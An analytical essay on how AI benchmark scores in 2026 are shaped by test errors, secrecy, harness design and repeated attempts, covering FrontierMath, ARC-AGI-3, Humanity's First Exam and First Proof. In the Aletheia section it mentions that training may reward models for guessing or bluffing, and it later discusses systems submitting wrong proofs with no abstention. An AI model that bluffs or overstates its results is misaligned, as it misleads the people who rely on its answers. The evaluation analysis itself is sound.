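When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, which is two or three problems. Over the following months the record rose to 13% with GPT-5 Pro, 19% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 31% with GPT-5.2 Pro and 38% with GPT-5.4 Pro. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed 97.6% for the company's new model.

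These scores come from two versions of the benchmark, so they do not form a single series. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original with a corrected version, v2. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, of which 41 are unpublished. The scores up to 38% come from the old version, and the 88% and 97.6% come from v2. Epoch AI says that models rank in a similar order on both versions but all score higher on v2.

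Correcting the faulty problems may explain part of the apparent rise from 38% to 88%. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 old problems. If all 19 faulty problems were among those 48 and were impossible to get right, then it solved 62% of the 29 sound ones, and the correction accounts for about 24 points of the 50-point rise. The real figure is probably lower, because a model can sometimes get a flawed problem right. Separating the effect of the correction from differences between models would require testing the same model on both versions.

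Epoch had also changed the test before v2. In November 2025 it raised the token limit tenfold because models increasingly ran out of tokens before finishing. It reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models, so other older results still reflected the lower limit. Technical failures also lowered some scores. Grok 4 scored 2%, but eight of its 48 attempts ran into connection errors, and Epoch generally marked such attempts wrong.

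The September result is easier to interpret than the earlier ones. Astra solved 40 of the 41 unpublished problems (97.6%), four more than Claude Fable 5.1 (87.8%). OpenAI had not received 20 of the original Tier 4 problems. Even if all seven problems removed in June were among those 20, 13 would remain, and Astra missed at most one of them. Unless OpenAI has since received those solutions, access to answers cannot explain Astra's score. Astra could clearly solve problems of this kind, but because it missed only one, the test can no longer show how much harder the problems it can solve might be.

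### Errors that outsiders could not find

The June correction dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath's original 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, and called the errors "small but critical". Its earlier estimates were lower. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. In October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third.

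The low estimates affected what Epoch told the public about AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* used the 10% figure in calculating that 20% of the problems were beyond the models of the time. Models had by then solved 57% of the problems at least once. If about 42% were in fact faulty, errors could account for nearly all of the 43% left unsolved. The match is not exact, because models had probably solved some faulty problems, but the calculation gives little support for the idea that many sound problems were too hard.

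Outsiders had no good way to correct the estimate. Epoch had published 12 problems and found a wording error in one, which several models had been answering correctly as worded. Twelve examples are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, especially if the benchmark's keeper chooses them as illustrations. If Epoch had published 50 problems drawn at random, about 21 would have been faulty, and specialists could have found many of those. OpenAI was the only other organisation with most of the solutions, so it was the only outside party able to check them on a large scale.

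Publishing a benchmark does not guarantee its accuracy, however. SWE-bench Verified was public, but its faulty problems went uncounted until OpenAI audited it in 2026. Epoch deserves credit for auditing its own benchmark and publishing an embarrassing result. Still, the audit of a private test depends on its keeper's willingness, while anyone can audit a public one.

Epoch could use the faulty answers to look for memorisation, by checking whether OpenAI's models matched its old wrong answers more often than rival models did. If the official solution to a problem was wrong, a model that had memorised it would have passed, but a correct answer would have been marked wrong. This check would be more sensitive than comparing overall scores, because two models are unlikely to reach the same wrong 20-digit number by chance. It would work only where ordinary reasoning would not lead to the same error.

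Because the problems are secret, readers also can't see what a score means in practice. The commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* wanted Epoch to publish each problem once all leading models could solve it, so that people could see what the models reliably do, but thought the agreement with OpenAI probably ruled this out. Releasing such a problem would do the benchmark little harm, since it no longer distinguishes between those models. OpenAI would have to consent, and the benchmark would gradually shrink.

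### Private tests in a public ranking

Secrecy matters more when private tests feed into a ranking that buyers use. On 3 September 2026, Willison (2026) noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 61, 5 points below Claude Fable 5.1, on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that compiles the index, reported that the two models were tied. Astra also moved from level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 6 points ahead of it. A change in the index more likely explains this than a change in a model less than a week old.

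Artificial Analysis raised the weight of private tests in the index to 40% that month and has changed it again in later versions. It is unclear whether the private tests produced the tie, but a 40% weight is enough to change a ranking. If one model leads by 5 points on the public tests, which make up the other 60%, it leads by 3 points in the index. A rival can cancel that lead by scoring 7.5 points higher on the private tests, whose questions readers cannot inspect.

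Giving private tests more weight in the index is useful because it gives developers less reason to train on public ones. But the index then has the weaknesses that FrontierMath exposed. A high rate of faulty questions could go unnoticed for years, and a developer with special access could gain an advantage that the ranking would not show. Payments could also bias results. xAI, for example, paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4 on FrontierMath and provided computing credits. Epoch disclosed this and said that it kept full editorial independence. The very low score it published is some evidence that it did.

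An evaluator could reduce these risks without publishing the whole test. It could let independent specialists examine a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate they find. It could also state who has seen the questions and answers, and report results on public and private questions separately so that readers can decide how much weight to give each.

### Problems that need no hiding

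Some benchmarks avoid secrecy by using questions too new to have been in the training data. *First Proof* describes one, RealMath, which takes research-level questions posted after the tested models' training data was collected. Its questions are public, and its maintainers plan to refresh them periodically. This works only if they do so often enough, since each new model may have learned the old questions.

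Epoch has turned to problems that nobody has solved, so there is no answer to leak. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of such problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution. Epoch retires a problem once someone solves it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a second set in September 2026, with 68 unsolved problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, using Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

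Anyone can inspect these open problems and check a claimed solution, but results on them are a poor substitute for an ordinary score. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the ones Epoch tried it on, so they could not have distinguished it from a much weaker model. Epoch thinks some of the problems probably cannot be solved in the required form, and it reports no percentages for individual systems.

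## ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's First Exam: how test conditions change a score

A difference in harness was only one possible explanation for o3-mini's conflicting scores on FrontierMath. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for AI models, shows a harness's effect much more clearly. In early September 2026, its maintainer published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden games, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released that November, examines a different test condition, whether a model has to be right once or every time.

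### A game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, maintains ARC-AGI-3. Each task is a turn-based game on a two-dimensional grid, with several levels and no stated rules or goal. The player has to try actions, see what changes, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player extends, retracts and rotates coloured mechanisms. People see the grid on a screen, while a model receives each frame as text.

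The score measures efficiency as well as success. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games before launch. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, and a model that needs many more actions loses marks even if it finishes. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

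ARC Prize divides the games into three sets. Anyone can play or train on the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set, and the companies that make them must agree not to retain any data. It uses a private set, which very few trusted parties can access, to decide its prize competition. Some AI companies donate to ARC Prize, but it says that sponsors get no access to the hidden games. OpenAI, by contrast, had most of the FrontierMath solutions.

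ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it measured the score itself on hidden games, according to its announcement of the label. By default the model gets no code tools. It gets no web search either, because its searches could leak the games. ARC Prize runs each setting only once. Its policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every published Astra run cost more, and the post on Astra does not explain the exception.

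ARC Prize compares scores on the public and semi-private sets to detect leaks. The public games are harder, so it expects semi-private scores to be higher, and it accepts outside submissions if the two scores are within 15 points. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, instead scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the semi-private ones (7.8%). The difference could be due to chance, since each score may come from a single run. But when scores are this low, a model could do several times better on games it had trained on and still meet the 15-point limit.

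### What each harness keeps

A model plays by answering a series of requests from the harness. Before it picks an action, it produces private reasoning, which the user doesn't see. The harness controls how much of this reasoning the model can access at the next request.

The Standard harness is the same for every company. It gives the model all the information needed to solve the game and any notes the model chose to write, but not its earlier private reasoning. If Astra works out that a patrol turns round at every wall but leaves this out of its notes, it has to work it out again.

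The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. With Astra, it carries the model's private reasoning forward in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed Sol's low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and it dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. ARC Prize replied that it used standard settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol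 beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

In September, ARC Prize ran Astra both ways at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Cost in thousands of dollars, Standard | Cost in thousands of dollars, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 26 | 17 |
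| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | 50 | 23 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, 62.7% from max and 99.9% from high. Changing only the harness changed the score by 36 points at max and 45 at high. The adapter also cost less at every level. In games that Astra solved under both harnesses at the same effort level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took a little over a quarter of the time. This fits OpenAI's explanation that a model without its earlier reasoning has to start afresh at each move.

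The bottom row suggests that retained reasoning is only part of the explanation. If an effort of "none" switches private reasoning off, the adapter had little reasoning to retain, yet Astra scored 61.5 points higher with the adapter than without it. Most of that gain would then have come from how the adapter handles the record of the game. ARC Prize turned both features on together, so its results cannot separate their effects. ARC Prize also doesn't explain why Astra scored twice as high on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little.

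### What the two scores predict

OpenAI's launch announcement reported the 99.9% score and said that Astra had saturated the benchmark. ARC Prize gave both scores in its opening sentence and described the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between companies. But it also wrote that Astra "clears this bar", which is hard to reconcile with a score of 62.7%.

Many readers saw 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, but only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces this mismatch and admits that the site's own launch coverage repeated it. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The mismatch exaggerated the progress, but this is still a very large gain between models that ARC Prize tested two months apart.

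Both of Astra's scores come from hidden games, so both are evidence of how it performs on unseen problems, but they apply to different circumstances. Someone who uses Astra through OpenAI's own products, which retain reasoning and compact long conversations, should expect results closer to the adapter score on games like these. A company that connects several models to one generic program of its own may get results closer to the Standard score.

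A harness can raise a score without making the model better at new problems if its designers build in their own understanding of the task. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness handmade for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter is different because its retained reasoning and compaction add no built-in knowledge of the games. Astra had to discover the rules itself, so it is wrong to dismiss its 99.9% score as a trick of the harness.

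There is also a good argument that the Standard harness is unfair to models. ARC Prize says it tries to give people and machines the same test, but a person remembers their thinking between moves, while a model in this harness keeps only its visible notes. ARC Prize replies that a future system with general intelligence should manage with those notes alone. That is a reasonable standard for general intelligence, but it is a poor guide to how well a product will work for someone who never has to use it with that restriction.

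The comparison with people also depends on the harness. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In a further test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and it built separate programs for the maze game to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

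Even a score of 99.9% is weak evidence of how well a model would work outside such games, because each game has a fixed goal and the same action always has the same effect. ARC Prize points out that the real world is more complex and open-ended, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### A ranking that reverses

Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, followed in November by 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The list gives one score per model without naming the harness, so Astra's adapter score appears in the same column as Sol's 7.78% from the Standard harness. This same comparison misled readers in September.

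Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report from December, gives quite different scores for the Standard harness, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon at 49.8%. OpenAI's model is ahead of Anthropic's in ARC Prize's list but about 11 points behind it on the Standard harness. The report is second-hand, but its adapter scores for GPT-6.2 and Argon match ARC Prize's list.

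This reversal makes the Standard harness more useful than Astra's results alone suggested. Three companies' models are now within three points of each other at the top of the list, so those scores hardly distinguish them, but the Standard scores still span 31 points. Some of that spread may reflect how well each model writes notes for itself, a narrower skill than solving new games, though ARC Prize's results don't show how much of it does.

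### Easy questions, sixteen times

ARC Prize's single runs don't show whether a model would do as well on a second attempt. Astra scored above 96% in all six adapter runs, which is reassuring, but most benchmark results come without such a check.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on questions that most people can answer. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four closely related variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many mugs at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

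Families receive two scores. Family pass@4 measures what a model is capable of, by checking whether it succeeds at least once in four attempts. Family pass^4 measures whether a user can depend on the model, by requiring a right answer to every variant on every attempt, or 16 out of 16.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and all scored 100% on family pass@4. They scored between 80.5% and 92.4% on family pass^4, with an average of 85.8%. Weaker models dropped much further. Among 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lowest score was 98.5% on family pass@4 and 18.6% on family pass^4.

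Part of this drop comes from requiring all 16 attempts to be right. If a model is right 98% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of doing so is 0.98^16, or about 72%.

| Right on a single attempt | Right on all 16, if attempts are independent |
|---|---|
| 96% | 52% |
| 98% | 72% |
| 99% | 85% |
| 99.5% | 92% |

The best models did better than this. They got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, so if their errors were independent, they would get all 16 right in only 52% to 72% of families. Their errors must therefore cluster in certain families. For example, a model that is always right on 90% of families and right 80% of the time on the rest would get 98% of single attempts right, and all 16 right in about 90% of families.

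These two models have identical ordinary scores, but a user would experience them very differently. Errors that can occur anywhere will eventually affect every kind of task, whereas if errors cluster in certain tasks, a company can identify those tasks by testing and send them to a person. Kelly and colleagues found such a cluster in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with questions about text and symbols.

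The measure that matters depends on the use. Someone who asks one question and can check the answer cares mostly about the single-attempt score. A firm that automates a process with 16 such steps needs every step to be right if one mistake spoils the result. But the firm cannot use family pass^4 to predict its own success rate, because the researchers chose questions that models were likely to fail.

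Every original question had to cause at least one error when five models tried it four times each. Easy questions can pass this filter. If all five models would get a question right 98% of the time, it still has a one in three chance of causing an error in 20 attempts. But the filter removes many questions that models almost never get wrong, so the scores probably understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general. The researchers also looked for questions where a failure would seem absurd, and took their categories from mistakes widely shared on social media.

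The same filter complicates claims of progress. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that the leading models improved significantly on the test over six months. But the researchers picked the questions in May and June because models then available had failed them, sometimes perhaps by bad luck. Later models would therefore score somewhat better than those five even if they were no more reliable. Google is also holding a competition to collect more everyday questions from the public that current models get wrong. Adding these could lower scores even if no model had become worse.

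### Google sets the exam and sits it

Google DeepMind wrote the questions, and Google's Gemini models compete on them. Only roughly 109 of the 544 questions (about 20%) are public, so outsiders cannot check most of the test for faults or for questions that happen to suit Gemini. As with OpenAI and FrontierMath, they also have to trust that the hidden questions do not reach the people who train the models.

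There is no sign so far that Google has gained much from its position. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol came first and second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. This makes a large advantage unlikely, but an advantage of a few points would be hard to detect because, with only 136 families, the 95% interval around the top score of 92.4% runs from about 87% to 96%.

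The choice of questions may have worked against Google. Of the five models used to filter them, two were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's. If newer models inherit weaknesses from older ones, choosing questions that these five models failed could have disadvantaged Google's newer models more than OpenAI's. Google could check this by publishing separate scores for the questions that each company's models failed.

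### The conditions to print beside a score

Developers should name the harness when they report a score, because changing the harness alone moved Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort and changed the order of Anthropic's and OpenAI's later models. For a test that runs over many steps, they should also say what the harness carries from one step to the next. Humanity's First Exam avoids most of this problem by asking for a single reply without outside tools.

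The number of attempts and the rule for combining them are equally important. "Four attempts" can mean that the model had to succeed at least once or all four times, and the weakest of the 12 representative models would score about 99% under the first rule and 19% under the second. If a test has variants, the developer should say whether the model had to solve all of them.

The reported computing budget should include both the reasoning effort and the cost, because a higher cost doesn't always mean more effort or a higher score. On the Standard harness, moving from low to maximum effort raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 62.7% and lowered the cost by about a third.

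Finally, the developer should say whether the questions were public, semi-private or private, and how the test's designers chose them. These details matter because ARC-AGI-3's public games are harder than its hidden ones, and Humanity's First Exam consists of questions that earlier models had failed.

These conditions fit on one line with the score. OpenAI's headline result would be reported as "99.9% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness, high reasoning effort, one run, $18,817." The best result on Humanity's First Exam would need to be reported as "92.4% of families, all four variants right on all four attempts", along with the reasoning effort, the share of the questions that is public, and the fact that Google both wrote the test and entered it.

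## First Proof: new research problems and a system that returned no solution

In a project called First Proof, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own unpublished research on 5 February 2026, along with encrypted answers that they would unlock on 13 February. The questions could be public because nobody had published the answers. Anyone could inspect the questions for faults, which is impossible with FrontierMath's hidden problems, but they could be used to test models on unseen problems only once.

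Google DeepMind tested Aletheia, an AI system for mathematical research that can report finding no solution, on the problems. Mathematicians judged its proofs of six problems correct, one of them by a split vote, and it gave no answer to the other four. OpenAI posted proofs of all ten problems and later said that at least five were probably right.

### Ten questions and a deadline

Most of the questions were lemmas, smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger theorem. The mathematician who posed each question already had a proof of about five pages or less. Models could search the web and had to produce a complete proof, which only a specialist could grade. The organisers warned in *First Proof* that ten questions with no marking scheme were not a benchmark.

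They had tried about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI before settling on ten. They opted out of letting the companies train on these conversations, but Google still stored them for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. Both companies therefore held some of the questions, though not the answers, before the challenge began. There is no sign that either company used them.

Scientific American reported that a proof nearly identical to the one for Problem 9 already existed, and that an archived copy of one organiser's website contained a sketch of a proof for Problem 1. The sketch was not enough for the best public models to solve Problem 1 in the organisers' trials, where they solved only Problems 9 and 10. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that outside groups linked several public models together during the challenge and solved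 only one more problem.

### How Aletheia works

Aletheia has three parts, all built on Google's Gemini model, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, explain:

1. The Generator writes a candidate proof.
2. The Verifier checks the proof and decides whether to approve it.
3. The Reviser reworks a proof that the Verifier has not approved, and the checking starts again.

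The loop stops when the Verifier approves a proof or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. Whether Aletheia abstains therefore depends on the Verifier, whereas some other systems abstain because their developers trained the model itself to decline.

The team found that Gemini detected errors it had missed while writing a proof if it read the finished proof separately from the reasoning that led to it. They suggest this may be because training rewards the model for guessing or bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

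The Verifier was less reliable on harder problems. Aletheia answered 29 of 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, with an accuracy of 98.3% on those it answered. On a set of exercises for doctoral students, its accuracy fell to just over 82%, even though it answered fewer than 60% of them. A user therefore can't assume that Aletheia's answers are equally trustworthy on every kind of problem.

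### Six proofs and four blanks

In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on two versions of Gemini, calling the results Aletheia A and Aletheia B. They pasted in the First Proof questions unchanged. They also added a second check, in which Gemini 3 Deep Think reviewed each approved proof like a journal referee. It rewrote proofs with minor faults and discarded any it classified as fundamentally wrong.

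| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No answer | No answer |

Aletheia's failures to return a solution have different causes. Sometimes it reported that it had found no solution and sometimes it ran out of time, but Feng and colleagues do not say which happened on each problem. On Problem 3, Aletheia B submitted a proof, and only the second check stopped it. A time-out is poor evidence that a system recognises its limits, because a longer run might have ended in a wrong proof.

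Problem 8 asks whether a certain kind of surface made of flat faces can always be smoothed. None of the experts who reviewed Aletheia B's proof found an error, but most thought two of the steps were vague. They largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether a journal would accept the proof after minor revisions, which was the team's definition of "correct". Three of the four specialists in the field judged it correct, as did two of the three mathematicians from neighbouring fields.

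Aletheia A's proof of Problem 7 was a clearer failure. It used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape, without proving the finiteness condition that the rule requires. The Verifier approved the proof. The second check classified it as fixable and rewrote it, but the error remained.

Such an error is hard for any AI checker to find, according to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which tests a GPT-5.4-based checker on the same proof. Counterexamples are scarce online, and the checker was easily distracted by an assumption that specialists take for granted. To test whether the checker could find the real error, the researchers had to state that assumption and cut the proof down to its first argument.

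Problem 7 also took about ten times as much computation as the largest of Aletheia's earlier runs, partly because the proofs needed more rounds before the Verifier accepted them. More rounds give the Verifier more chances to approve a false proof. If a checker wrongly approves 5% of false proofs and its mistakes are independent, it has a 64% chance of approving at least one false proof out of 20.

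In all, twelve proofs passed both checks, and the experts rejected three of them. If Aletheia B's proof of Problem 8 also counts as a failure, a third of the proofs Aletheia returned were not good enough.

### OpenAI's ten proofs

OpenAI (2026) posted ten proof attempts from an unreleased model at midnight on 14 February, as the challenge closed. It first claimed six probable solutions, as eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* recounts, but withdrew its claim on Problem 2 after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Its remaining claims were for Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, and several other attempts were still under review.

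OpenAI probably solved Problems 4 and 6, for which Aletheia returned no solution, so both problems were probably within reach of some AI systems at the time. Together, the two companies' systems appear to have solved every problem except 1 and 3.

The value of Aletheia's blanks depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer when a right one earns 1 point:

| Submission | Right | Wrong | Blank | Points |
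|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 − 2L |
| Aletheia B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 − L |
| Better Aletheia proof of each problem | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 − 5L |

Even Aletheia A, the weaker version, scores higher than OpenAI's model if the penalty for a wrong proof is more than a third of the credit for a right one. The table follows the majority verdict on Problem 8 and counts all of OpenAI's unconfirmed attempts as wrong, so it may overstate Google's advantage. The appropriate penalty is probably high, because a specialist may need hours or days to find the error in a wrong proof. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Howlett that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

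### Autonomy, selection and grading

Google's claim that Aletheia worked without human help is plausible. Its team published the prompts and raw outputs, and said nobody interacted with the system while it worked on the proofs, even to ask for clarification. They emailed the proofs to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, so Aletheia could not have copied the official answers. But nobody outside Google watched the run, and the email is not evidence of how the team obtained the proofs.

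OpenAI's run was less autonomous. Its researchers sometimes asked the model to refine or clarify its reasoning, and the process included exchanges with ChatGPT for checking and formatting, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. The Stack reports that the researchers did not keep clear records of the transcripts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the prompting helped.

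The headline of six correct proofs also depends on a human choice. Neither version of Aletheia got all six right. The team picked the better proof for each problem and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they drew on their own expertise to do so. A mathematician in the field might be able to make the same choice, but a user who cannot judge the proofs would have to pick a version and accept four or five right answers out of six. (The team had also started a third version, but stopped it after it solved Problems 2 and 9.)

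Google recruited the graders as well. At least two academic mathematicians assessed the proofs of each problem, and some of them had ties to Google. There is no evidence of bias, and Google sought more opinions on Problem 8 after one of its own mathematicians raised doubts. But the team later changed its mind about three of the nine proofs by Aletheia A and B that it had assessed before the deadline. It had accepted an inadequate proof, guessed that a correct one was wrong, and misunderstood an expert's opinion of a third.

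### What six out of ten can show

If the ten questions were a random sample of similar research problems, Aletheia's score of 60% would give a 95% interval of about 31% to 83% for the share of such problems it would solve. For Aletheia A alone, which got four right, the interval would be about 17% to 69%.

The sample was not random, however. The organisers chose questions from their own work that fitted on a page and had short proofs, with at most one question from each organiser. *First Proof* overstates its case when it describes them as coming from the "true distribution" of questions that mathematicians work on, because the ten questions leave out problems that need long proofs and problems that nobody has solved. An October 2026 study, *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, instead tests models on a random sample from a collection of human mathematicians' conjectures, which makes it easier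 to say what population a score describes.

The result is much stronger evidence of what AI systems can do than of how often they do it. Aletheia's correct proofs show that a system could produce publishable arguments for research questions whose official answers it had not seen. But even if all six chosen proofs are right, the 95% interval for the accuracy of such proofs runs from about 61% to 100%, and this again assumes that someone picks the better of two.

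### Seven hundred open problems

The checker looked much less reliable in an earlier run. In December 2025, Google DeepMind tried a previous version of Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a public database of Paul Erdős's conjectures. Google reported that only 6.5% of the answers that passed the Verifier were useful, so a mathematician would have to read about 15 of them to find a useful one.

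Feng and colleagues credit Aletheia with solving four open questions autonomously in the run, though they say that most of the solved problems turned out to be quite elementary. They excluded another solution because the problem closely resembled one from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team.

A low rate of useful answers does not necessarily mean that the Verifier had become worse at spotting errors. Suppose a checker approves 90% of right proofs and 10% of wrong ones. The share of approved proofs that are right then depends heavily on what the Generator produces:

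| Right proofs among those the Generator writes | Right proofs among those the checker approves |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |

These figures are invented, but they show how the same checker could be reliable on exercises and nearly useless on open problems. When right proofs are rare, even a checker that seldom approves wrong proofs can approve more wrong proofs than right ones. This checker would have to approve fewer than 1 in 100 wrong proofs for half of its approved proofs in the bottom row to be right.

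The calculation assumes that every right answer is useful. Some of the other 93.5% of answers may have been sound but trivial, or may have answered a slightly different question from the one Erdős meant, so the figure is not purely an error rate. The difference hardly matters to a mathematician who has to read the answers.

Feng and colleagues describe the First Proof result as a promising increase in accuracy over the version of the system used for the Erdős problems. The system had improved, but the questions had also changed. Every First Proof question had a short proof that a human had already found, while the Erdős problems had no known solution and some may be far beyond current methods. Google could separate the effects of these changes by running the newer version on the same 700 Erdős problems.

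### The second round

The organisers set up a non-profit foundation and ran a stricter round between March and June 2026. Entrants could use only models that the public could access by 28 May, either directly or through a harness whose code First Proof could publish (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). First Proof ran every system itself, giving each one ten new problems at once and up to 24 hours, with no further human input. It then released the proofs, logs, costs and referees' reports.

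These rules removed doubt about whether the systems worked autonomously, but they excluded the strongest ones. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that Aletheia could not enter because it was not public, and neither could the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In March, the organisers were still open to running private models themselves.

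Two or three specialists, from a group of thirty, graded each proof without knowing which system had written it. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. OpenAI and Anthropic had donated to First Proof, which used some of the money for research grants to the referees, but blind grading made it hard to favour a donor.

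| Entrant | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich and Aarhus, ProofCouncil | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA, Moonshot Harness | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton, Momus | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because errors on OpenAI's servers kept it from answering Problem 6. It mainly used the same model as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which solved that problem, so the organisers think it would probably have passed. Princeton's team said that technical faults had corrupted its run. UCLA and OpenAI both received passing verdicts on five problems, and OpenAI had one more proof that the referees considered essentially flawless, although Castelvecchi ranks UCLA ahead.

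The ProofCouncil harness spent 27 times as much as ChatGPT alone to solve one more problem, and a difference of one problem in ten could easily be luck. But ProofCouncil also produced the round's most impressive proof, a new approach to Problem 5, which the three other entrants failed to solve.

### The problems that nobody solved

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. No system did so for Problem 4 (metric geometry), Problem 8 (matroids, which generalise the idea of independence in algebra) or Problem 10 (von Neumann algebras).

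How long mathematicians had needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether the models could solve it. Problem 6 took its authors four to five months of serious work, yet two systems gave essentially flawless proofs. Larry Guth solved Problem 4 in about two weeks, spending a third of his time on it, but no system made much progress.

Similarity to published work seems to have mattered more. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a published proof by the same mathematician, Richard Schwartz. He had estimated that a good graduate student could solve the problem fairly quickly with that proof but might need years without it.

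Problem 2 was unseen in the usual sense, because nobody had published the question or its answer. But success on it is evidence that models can transfer a known argument to a new setting, and gives little evidence about whether they can find such an argument themselves. Two of the three successful proofs did not cite Schwartz's paper, and the third cited it only as background for another part of the argument. A reader who did not know the paper would have overestimated how much the systems had worked out.

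### Wrong proofs instead of blanks

No entrant in the second round deliberately left a problem blank. The four systems submitted 39 proofs, of which 17 passed and 22 failed. The server errors caused the only blank.

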